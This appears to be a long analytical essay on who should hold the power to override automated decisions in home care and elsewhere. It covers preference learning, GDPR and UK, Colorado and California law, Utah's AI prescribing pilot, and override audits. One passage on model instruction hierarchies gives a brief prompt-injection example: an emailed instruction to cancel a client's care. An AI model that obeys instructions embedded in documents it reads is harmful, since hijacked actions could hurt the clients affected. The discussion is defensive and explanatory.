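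The same incentive arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest participant can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the participant pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that a method that never rewards dishonesty can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare for k people, or a tenth for ten people.

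The proposed compromise is to estimate each person's preferences, take the median for each feature, and allow for the remaining uncertainty by planning for a bad case. Under further assumptions, people gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. A median limits exaggeration by ignoring extreme values, even when they are honest. It would ignore the request for twelve checks and settle on two. But in the original house, six of the ten residents gain 5 from the checks, so the median value is +5, and a simple median would approve the checks even though the residents lose 10 in total.

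### What a single preference model hides

Fitting one preference model to everyone can hide disagreement, even if everyone is honest. The standard method gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If 60% of residents prefer checks, the model scores checks 0.41 above no checks. The difference would also be 0.41 for ten people who all slightly prefer checks but choose them in only 60% of their answers.

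*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when a model's data omits something that affects people's answers. In its hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' feedback. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms those who need it.

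They prove that when all pairs of options are equally common in the data, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. Suppose the house also considers a bed alarm. Six residents rank checks first, having neither second and the alarm last. Four rank having neither first, the alarm second and checks last. Checks average 60%, because six of the ten residents prefer them to each alternative. Having neither gets 40% against checks and 100% against the alarm, an average of 70%. Adding the alarm, which is nobody's first choice, therefore moves having neither from below checks to above them.

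Residents can also gain by lying under Borda count. If three of the six who want checks pretend to prefer the alarm to having nothing, the average for having nothing falls to 55% and checks come first again.

The system can't learn how much people care by collecting more comparisons. The residents would choose checks by six to four whether the four objectors lost 10 each or 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can identify the option with the highest average value from comparisons alone. The agency therefore has to ask people how large their losses are or observe this in some other way, despite the risk of exaggeration.

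### Models that keep the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several possible values. The spread represents differences caused by factors missing from the model's inputs, such as who is answering, so it doesn't disappear as the model gets more data.

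One measure of the problem is r², the share of the variation in value that the model's inputs explain. In the shared house, the average value is 0 without checks and −1 with them, but individual residents' values for checks range from −10 to +5. This gives an r² of about 0.01, so almost all the variation comes from differences between residents.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some people had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined without labels. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. This fell to 13% when the version with separate probabilities ranked answers by the low end of their range, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.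 In the house, such a ranking would work much like the rule that protects the worst-off resident, and would reject the checks.

The mean-and-variance version has a weakness. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A rule such as "call a human if the standard deviation exceeds 5" would therefore have no fixed meaning.

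They solve this by adding two rough judgements of each option, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" means at least 5. If 84% of people find an option acceptable and 50% find it good, a bell curve that fits these figures has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Other reward models and language models made the extra judgements in the experiments, but residents should make them for checks on bedrooms.

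A bell curve still has only one peak. For the house, it would have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 7, so its most likely value would be one that no resident holds. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model that can represent several peaks. It refines random noise step by step into a possible score, and repeats this to build a distribution. They also show that disagreement between people is common. In one dataset where several people compared the same pairs of answers, they took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs.

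The model is only moderately useful for detecting disagreement. In another dataset, where people rated answers from 0 to 4, its scores formed separate groups for 56% of the answers on which ratings differed by at least two points, but also for 38% of the others. If the agency called a human whenever the scores formed separate groups, people would disagree about roughly 53% of the flagged cases, compared with 43% of all cases.

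The spread is better at identifying decisions that the model may get wrong. In one test of helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons the model was least sure about, and its accuracy rose from 81% on all comparisons to 88% on the rest. At those rates, if an agency sent a human the 60 least certain of its system's 200 decisions, those 60 would include about 22 of the system's 38 mistakes. This supports human review, but reviewing 60 decisions takes time, and the reviewer also needs to know whether a case is uncertain or disputed.

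Comparing several AI agents may help identify cases on which people disagree. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorted cases by whether the agents' reasoning and conclusions differed. People disagreed most where the agents reasoned similarly but reached different conclusions, though only slightly more than where both differed. These categories identified disputed cases better than measuring how much the agents' reasoning differed, because agents often reason differently about cases on which people agree.

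Automated scores need more checking where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less closely for answers on which human raters disagreed. A system should therefore show the reviewer a breakdown of people's views instead of a single score, including who holds each view where privacy allows.

### People who cannot decide

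A single person can also be torn between options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and language models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people often chose it in nearly all the scenarios, while most of the models rarely or never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did.

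The models' choices of patient also varied less than people's. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice in a scenario, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. The models generally agreed with people when every consideration favored the same patient, but often departed from the majority when the considerations conflicted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

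Rewording the undecided option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. Fine-tuning on people's decisions did make models choose the coin flip, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Increasing the randomness of the models' output didn't solve the problem either. At the highest setting, two models almost always chose the coin flip, but they also produced a lot of gibberish.

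Reversing the order in which a model sees the options can reveal when its firm answer has little support. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the scenarios, all of which involved patients with different numbers of dependants. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference never changed. If reversing the order of two residents' requests changes a system's recommendation, the agency should treat the case as undecided and give it to a human.

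It can be reasonable not to favour either side. If two residents have equally strong claims to the only carer available tonight, tossing a coin or taking turns is fairer than inventing a difference between them. Both are poor ways to decide on checks in the shared house, because one side loses twice as much per person and exemptions may be possible.

### When overrides contradict each other

A resident may cancel a check that her roommate has asked for, or a night manager may restart checks that a resident has just stopped. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), developers usually train language models to serve a single person. When several people share a model, the software may combine their messages into a single user's text, with a name before each message. Such a system could easily treat two people's conflicting instructions as one person changing her mind, and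 follow the latest one.

That would be a bad rule, because it rewards whoever presses the button last. The agency should instead set a procedure in advance:

1. The system records who gave each override and what it covers, then checks whether it can carry out both. If one resident cancels checks and another asks for them, and they have separate rooms, there is no conflict.
2. A resident's decision about her own room prevails over other residents' wishes and over staff preferences. A proxy takes her place only for decisions she can't make herself. For anything the residents share, the decision goes to a person or body the agency has already named.
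3. Until that decision, the system follows a holding arrangement that staff have chosen for this type of conflict. It doesn't start anything new that intrudes on someone, but continues existing care that a person depends on, such as turning a resident who can't move herself.
4. The system immediately tells both overriders and the staff on duty about the conflict. It tells them and any other affected residents what will happen tonight, who will decide and by when.

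In a double room where only one person wants checks, the holding arrangement would be no new checks. This temporarily favours the objector, because an unwanted check would harm her more (10) than a night without a wanted check would harm her roommate (5). The comparison would change if the roommate had seizures and the check could save her life. Staff should then continue the roommate's care, perhaps with a quieter method such as a sensor under her own mattress, and get an urgent decision.

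The holding arrangement needs a deadline. If nine residents each gained 5 a night from a shared service and one lost 10, the house would lose a net 35 for every night of delay. Without a deadline, the objector would have a permanent veto because nobody had decided. She shouldn't be able to restart the delay by repeating the same objection after losing, though she should be able to raise new facts.

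Not everyone the system informs needs to know the reasons for a resident's choice. A resident may refuse checks because she is incontinent and doesn't want a carer to notice, and her neighbours have no claim to that information. The person deciding may need it, but should receive it only if the resident agrees or the law allows it.

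## Deciding who has the authority to override

When two residents give contradictory instructions about something they share, a designated person or body must settle the matter. A governing body, such as a legislature, a regulator or the agency's own board, names that person or body before the system goes into use. It also decides which decisions people may override, whether they act before or after a decision takes effect, and whether they must give a reason.

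The answers can differ between decisions by the same system. A home-care agency in England might settle them like this:

| Decision | Who may override | When | Reasons owed | Who hears a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a carer to the woman's home | She may, or her son as attorney if she can't decide | At any time, including at the door | None from her, a short written reason from her son | A case worker, then the Court of Protection |
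| Refusing her a carer she asks for | A senior case worker | Within two days, while existing care continues | Written reasons to her | A manager outside the team, then the ombudsman |
| Dimming the corridor lights in a shared house | The house manager, after a residents' vote | After a week's trial | A notice to residents | A residents' panel |

The woman doesn't have to give anyone a reason for keeping a stranger out of her house, but her son does when he decides how she will spend the night. Other people need to know his reason to judge whether it concerns her interests or his own.

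Refusing her a carer is a different kind of decision, because she has asked for one and so her wishes are known. The dispute is about whether she is entitled to staff time that other clients also need. Most law on automated decisions concerns disputes like this.

### Stake, knowledge, accountability and choice

Suppose the woman can no longer decide about the carer. If authority belongs to whoever has the most at stake, it belongs to her, since she loses 30 if she gets an unwanted carer and nobody else loses nearly as much. If it belongs to whoever has the best information about her nights, it should go to the neighbour who looks in every evening, or perhaps to the system. If it belongs to whoever must answer for the result, the case worker has a strong claim. If it belongs to the person she chose, it goes to her son, who holds her power of attorney.

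Having a stake in a decision is a good reason to give a client the power to refuse it, because she bears most of the consequences of refusing. It is a weaker reason to give her the power to demand something, since her gain may be another client's loss. A governing body also has to limit which stakes count. A son who sleeps on his mother's sofa whenever no carer comes has a real stake in her care, and a rule that added up stakes could let him and a worried sister outvote her. Stakes also don't determine who should act for a client when she can't act for herself.

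Giving authority to whoever knows most makes sense for questions that have the same answer no matter who asks, such as whether two medicines interact. When the decision depends on a person's wishes, this rule is unstable, because the right to decide could shift with each new study of who predicts those wishes most accurately.

Accountability gives other people someone to question, discipline or replace, but it can distort the decision. The woman's family will blame the case worker if the woman falls while she is alone, but perhaps nobody will if she lies awake because a stranger is in the house. Suppose the case worker therefore treats an unwanted carer as a harm of 5 instead of 30. The case worker will then send a carer whenever the chance that the woman wants one is above 33%, although sending one is better for the woman on average only if that chance is above 75%.

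Besides naming a proxy, the affected person can choose whether a machine may decide about her at all, or ask that her proxy see its prediction first. Her choice is a strong ground for authority if she knew the alternatives and could have refused. It is weaker if she ticked a box to get a service she couldn't do without. Her choice also gives her no authority over other people.

A governing body can use different grounds for different kinds of authority. The agency could base the right to refuse on what a person has at stake, let the woman choose who stands in for her, require anyone who checks facts to have the relevant knowledge, and give disputes to someone accountable. The advantage is that a case worker's expertise or a manager's responsibility is never a reason to enter the woman's bedroom against her wishes.

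### European law and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

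The person who intervenes works for the organisation and may confirm the machine's decision. The affected person's consent can allow a machine to decide about her, but it doesn't give her control over the result.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. PPC Land reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and permanently for persistently low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions and that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about them. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal and that the company says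 its policies include human reviews.

The drivers clearly wanted to keep working. The uncertainty in each case was whether the driver had committed fraud or served passengers badly, and a human reviewer's job would have been to decide that correctly.

A French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 of the drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later. GDPR fines go to the state, so a driver who lost income has to claim compensation separately.

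A system can fall under Article 22 even when a human formally makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court was concerned that otherwise the agency could avoid the rule by only producing scores, and the lender could avoid it by having an employee read them.

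Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires an override, which belongs to staff appointed by the organisation using the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. People affected by a decision, such as job applicants, borrowers and patients, cannot override it under this article, though Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions.

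From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules cover the uses listed in Annex III. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, so the rules could cover a council's home-care system. The woman's wishes would matter to the council's overseers only indirectly, for example because an unwanted carer could infringe her right to privacy. An overseer who checked that she was eligible and that the carer was competent could reasonably think they had done their job.

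### The United Kingdom's safeguards

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22C, which contains the safeguards, to the UK's GDPR. If an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person affected information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention from the organisation and contest the decision. As under the EU's GDPR, the reviewer doesn't have to follow her wishes.

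The old ban largely remains for health data. Article 22B forbids a solely automated significant decision that relies even partly on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets stricter conditions about contracts, law and the public interest. A care record contains a lot of health data, and sending an overnight carer into someone's home is probably a significant decision. An English agency would therefore normally need either the woman's explicit consent or meaningful human involvement before its system sent anyone.

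The Act sets a different standard for the police. They can withhold the Article 22C-style safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The affected person may have no part in this, in which case the police can check only whether they themselves think the decision was right.

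For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. On that wording, a decision would fall outside the rule if an officer could veto it, even if he never used that power. The same Act sets a stricter standard for employers, requiring meaningful human involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, a legal directory, it concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Those employers would not have known to tell applicants about the rights that apply to such decisions.

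The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report published on 14 September, concludes that UK law on these harms is patchy and adds that people often don't know AI is affecting them. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that the system's output hasn't shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. He argues that even such a reviewer does not replace the affected person's own route to challenge the decision.

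*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 formal recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, approval of high-risk systems before use, and a duty to disclose and explain the use of AI in decisions that significantly affect people. None of them is law. The government had two months to answer, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

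### Colorado and California

Colorado's governor signed the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the rules require employers to show that a human's review was real.

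Colorado presumes that a system's score, ranking or recommendation of a person materially influenced an employer's decision if the employer looked at it before or during that decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that whoever decided independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A hiring manager who saw each candidate's score but also interviewed everyone and read their work samples could probably rebut the presumption, while one who hired the top name on the list without looking further could not.

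Evidence that the employer has departed from the system's output also helps. This is sensible, though an employer could produce such evidence by rejecting a few good recommendations. Whether reviewers really exercise judgement has to be measured, because paperwork alone can't show it.

When a covered system contributes to an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. If the person asks for a human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The law firm Seyfarth reports that the proposed rules also included a call for an independent reviewer where feasible. Ogletree, another law firm, notes that under the proposed rules employers would pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while correcting wrong data.

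These duties have limited force for now. Staney points out that the adopted rules are not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Even in its strongest form, the law would do little for the woman if her problem were an unwanted carer, because her rights begin with an adverse outcome and sending a carer she doesn't want isn't one. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces access to something, or offers it on materially worse terms.

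If the agency refused her a carer she wanted, she could ask for a review. But a wanted carer is worth 10 a night to her, so she could lose 450 if the review took the full 45 days, and she wouldn't get those nights back even if the final decision was correct. She could also correct factual errors in her record, such as a note that a stranger had stayed when it was her sister. But she couldn't demand a change to the 80%, because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, predictions and scores are not correctable.

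California's new rules under its consumer privacy law start on the same day. A covered business must let people opt out of automated decisions in favour of another process, or let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. Before using the system, the business must tell people what would happen if they opted out and that it may not retaliate against them.

An opt-out gives the affected person more authority than any of the review rights above, because she can refuse an automated decision before it is made. The business doesn't have to offer one if it provides the appeal instead. Some hiring and admission tools that assess only a person's ability to perform are exempt from the requirement altogether.

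California's rules cover providing a service as well as denying it, so they might apply to the provision of an unwanted carer if overnight care counted as healthcare. They apply only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. They do not apply if the decision involves a human who understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

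The Mental Capacity Act gives the woman's wishes much more weight than any of these rules.

| Rule | Who gets the power | What the affected person's wishes can do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human at the organisation | Allow automation by consent, and inform a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff whom the organisation appoints | Nothing directly |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A human at the organisation | Inform a review |
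| Colorado's rules | A human reviewer, after an adverse outcome | Start a review, and correct the facts |
| California's rules | The person herself by opting out, or a reviewer on appeal | Decide whether a machine decides, if the business offers an opt-out |
| Mental Capacity Act | The person, or a proxy if she lacks capacity | Settle the matter while she has capacity, and guide it afterwards |

The laws on automated decisions mostly grew out of disputes over jobs, loans and benefits, where everyone knows what the applicant wants, so it makes sense that they concentrate on correctness. But an agency that does no more than comply with them could respect all of the woman's data rights and still send her someone she doesn't want.

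### Utah's staged authority

Authority can also shift from humans to a system as evidence builds. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they take effect. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample of them.

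In the first stage, nothing happens without a doctor's agreement. In the second, a doctor can still stop a treatment, but the patient may already have used it for some days. In the third, most prescriptions never reach a doctor, and the sample that doctors review mainly shows whether the system's rules need changing.

Even if the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the system may still make some. If its true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors in n prescriptions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 3% and n at 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An error rate of 3% or more would therefore have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 error-free prescriptions, the bound falls to about 0.6%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free prescriptions.

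One error changes the figures noticeably. The upper bound would be about 4.7% if the physicians found one in the first 100, and about 0.9% if they found one in the first 500.

A 0.6% bound on the error rate still allows 60 errors among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for a cream that could irritate the skin but not for a drug that could stop the heart. The same 500 cases can therefore justify handing over one decision but not another, which is a good reason for Utah to start with a few topical treatments.

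The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the first 500. If only 25 of those were over 60, and the system made no errors among them, the error rate for that age group could still be as high as about 11%. Changing the model or the list of treatments also weakens the evidence, so the system should go back to an earlier stage after a major update.

It also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, 500 clean reviews rule out a rate of detected errors above 0.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. This matters most in the first stage, when a physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next ten.

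A weekly sample is weak protection against rare errors. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the system gets 0.6% wrong. The sample would include an error in only about 11% of weeks. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the sample would include an error in 64% of weeks. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a serious deterioration fairly quickly, but it can't confirm that a very low error rate has stayed low.

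Physicians in the pilot can judge whether a treatment is medically suitable, but they are less able to judge whether the patient wants it. She might prefer mild acne to the dry skin that some treatments cause. This hardly matters for acne, since she asked for help and can choose not to use the cream. Utah has assigned the authority to check whether treatment decisions are correct in stages, and the patient keeps the power to refuse.

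The home-care agency could copy the stages, but it would have to count a visit as an error if the woman didn't want it, and no doctor or manager could find those errors by reading her file. In the first stage, the agency would ask each client before sending a carer. In the second, it would ask afterwards, which is acceptable only for changes a client can easily undo, such as a different meal. It shouldn't move overnight carers into the second stage even after 500 successes, because each client should still decide who enters her home, even if a good record makes it more likely that she wants a carer.

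### Whom a language model is told to follow

Many systems that make or recommend decisions run on language models from a few large developers, which publish their own rules about whose instructions the models should follow. These rules apply before any law does because they shape how the model treats each message it receives.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the companies and individuals that build products on the model ("operators"), and the users who talk to it through those products. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, though the constitution says this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator can restrict what the model does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. For example, the model should always tell users what it can't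 help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own rules come first, some of which nobody else can change. Next come instructions from developers (whom Anthropic calls operators), then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that developers and users can override. Quoted text, files and web search results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

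Suppose the agency builds its system on one of these models and a case worker types the requests. The agency is the operator and the case worker is the user. The woman is neither, so if she writes "no more strangers in my house" and the case worker pastes it into the system, her words have the same standing as any other document. In the terms used here, her override is advisory, and the case worker's instruction outranks it.

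Both companies have good reason for this, because a model that obeyed every instruction in every document would be easy to hijack. Anyone could email it an instruction to cancel a client's care. The rules still protect third parties. Anthropic wants Claude to remain honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, and OpenAI's rules against causing harm cover people outside the conversation. These protections limit what the model does to the woman, but they don't give her the power to decide.

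Making her a user solves only part of the problem, because ranking people by their role in a conversation can't show who will have to live with the decision. If she has the agency's app on her tablet, her cancellation counts as a user's instruction, but the agency could still configure the system to ignore it. If her son picks up the tablet, he becomes the user.

The agency has to supply that information itself. As the operator, it can instruct the model that a client's refusal of a visit to her own home is binding, whoever delivers it, and that staff may not reverse it. The agency should also confirm any refusal that arrives through someone else, because the son could invent one. Both companies' rules allow such an instruction. Without it, whether the woman's refusal stands depends on the model's general concern for people who aren't giving it orders.

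### A human decision or a better one

People who claim a right to a human decision usually also want a correct one. These goals conflict when a machine makes fewer mistakes than the human who would replace it, because requiring a human for every decision would then leave more people with the wrong result.

The conflict is smaller if only people who ask for a human review get one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions about benefits and gets 60 wrong. A human reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong decisions but overturns 10% of the right ones. If the reviewer re-examines all 1,000, 12 of the original errors remain and 94 right decisions become wrong, so total errors rise from 60 to 106.

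Now suppose that only 100 people ask for a review, and 40 of them have received a wrong decision. The reviewer corrects 32 of those decisions and wrongly changes 6 of the 60 correct ones, so the total number of wrong decisions falls to 34. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but people often know when a decision about them is based on a mistake. With these error rates, reviews on request reduce errors as long as more than one in nine requests concerns a wrong decision.

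This result supports Article 22C and Colorado's review right better than it supports a rule that a human must approve every decision. But reviewing decisions only on request misses some errors, because hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they received by mistake, and some people with a good case are too ill or too tired to ask. An agency could reach some of those people by offering a review to everyone it turns down, instead of waiting for requests.

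If the human would do worse even on the cases people appeal, the claim to a human decision needs a basis other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof and colleagues, 2023), which Crick cites, points out that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. They also justify decisions, take responsibility for them and slow them down, among other purposes. Greater accuracy makes correcting errors less important, but the other purposes remain. A woman who has lost her care may want to explain her situation to someone who can be moved by it, and to know who is answerable if they refuse.

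A case worker who doesn't have the final say can still explain the system's decision, listen to the affected person and take responsibility for having used the system. But listening loses much of its point if nothing the person says could change the result. If the system makes the decision because it is more accurate, the case worker should at least be able to add what the person says to the evidence and have the system decide again.

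How much accuracy someone should be able to give up for a human decision depends on who the mistakes would harm. If a patient prefers a doctor who is right 90% of the time to a machine that is right 94% of the time, and only her own health is at stake, she should be free to choose the doctor. A father who makes the same choice for his child exposes the child to the extra errors, so his preference should count for less. When officials allocate scarce kidneys, one applicant's wish for a human decision could deprive another applicant of a transplant. The applicants are then entitled to whichever process is fairer and more accurate, and to an explanation from a person.

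People should also be able to choose a machine over a human. Someone may prefer a machine because she has met prejudice from human officials, or because the only case worker in her town is her neighbour. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in reviews has a sound purpose, since a reviewer who consults a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. Read strictly, though, the ban would also stop the reviewer from using a language model to search years of notes for something the woman once said about her nights. Banning only scores and recommendations would protect the reviewer's independence and still allow such searches.

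In the carer case, the decision that counts is the woman's. An agency could replace her cancel button with a right to have a case worker review the decision and still comply with most laws on automated decisions, but that would give her decision to someone else.

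## Checking whether overrides help the people affected

Even the right person can use the power to override badly. A case worker who cancels carers that clients want and keeps unwanted ones leaves those clients worse off than if nobody had intervened. The home-care agency can find out whether this is happening only by comparing its staff's decisions with what clients wanted. The woman's own refusal of a carer stands whatever an audit finds, so the audit covers only overrides by case workers, managers and proxies.

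### An audit procedure

The agency could run the audit in four steps:

1. Log every proposal, including those nobody overrode, with the system's estimate, what the reviewer saw, what they decided and how long they took.
2. Draw one random sample of overridden proposals and another of untouched ones.
3. Have someone with no stake in the result ask the clients in both samples what they wanted, without mentioning what the system proposed or what the reviewer did.
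4. Compare each answer with the proposal and with the final decision.

The cases that case workers left unchanged matter because they include every proposal that should have been blocked but wasn't. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the agency's software sends case workers only the proposals with low confidence scores, they never see the mistakes with high scores.

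The samples have to be random to show how common mistakes are, but a targeted search is better for finding them. In a test on hiring decisions, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by a measure of bias. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. But harmed candidates were about 11 times as common in that top 5% as among all decisions, so treating it as a typical sample would greatly overestimate the problem. The agency needs both kinds of review and should keep their results separate.

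Complaints can't replace the survey. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. An 84-year-old who depends on the agency, for example, has reason not to complain about a carer she didn't want.

The best time to ask the client is after the reviewer has decided but before any carer sets out. The agency can then follow the client's answer, so the audit doesn't cause any unwanted visits. A client who answers a week later may have changed her mind because of the visits. For clients who can't answer, the agency has to rely on what they said earlier and how they react to visits. It should report those cases separately because the evidence is weaker.

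### What the figures mean

Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals to send a carer, and 200 of them go against the client's wishes. Reviewers override 100 proposals. If the client did not want 60 of those visits, the reviewers correct 60 errors and create 40 new ones by blocking visits the client wanted, so errors fall from 200 to 180. If only 40 were unwanted, errors rise to 220. The last column shows the result when reviewers pick 100 proposals at random.

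| | 60 overrides right | 40 overrides right | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| New errors | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Errors left | 180 | 220 | 260 |
| Change in value to clients | +1,400 | +600 | −200 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. The override rate is 10% in every column, so it can't show whether more than half are right.

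How often overrides must be right to help depends on the stakes. The last row of the table uses the carer's values, where cancelling an unwanted carer saves 30 and cancelling a wanted one loses 10. Overriding then helps if more than 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of the overrides are right. Reviewers whose overrides are wrong 60 times out of 100 still help clients on average, but they also increase the number of errors, so an agency that reports only error counts would miss the benefit.

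The share of overrides that are right also doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. If 200 proposals are wrong, a case worker who overrides only five, all correctly, leaves 195 errors in place. The agency should therefore report the missed-block rate too. In the first column, reviewers miss 140 of the 200 unwanted carers (70%) and wrongly block 40 of the 800 wanted ones (5%).

To estimate these figures, the agency might ask all 100 clients whose proposals were overridden and 150 of the other 900. Suppose 60 of the 100 and 23 of the 150 didn't want a carer. Scaling up the second group gives about 138 of the 900, so roughly 198 of the system's 1,000 proposals were unwanted. If the agency pooled the 250 answers instead, it would wrongly conclude that about a third of all proposals were unwanted, because it asked a much larger share of the clients whose proposals were overridden.

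These are still rough estimates. With a sample of 150, the number of missed blocks could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 185. If reviewers were right in 60 of 100 overrides, their long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, so the agency can barely rule out that they do no better than chance. Ten overrides are too few to judge a single case worker this way.

### The outcome nobody sees

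Most research on overrides measures what happened after the decision, not what the affected people wanted. But the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem.

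Missing outcomes can make the data almost useless on its own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with an algorithm. The researchers first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, then that every one would have behaved badly. Across that range of assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

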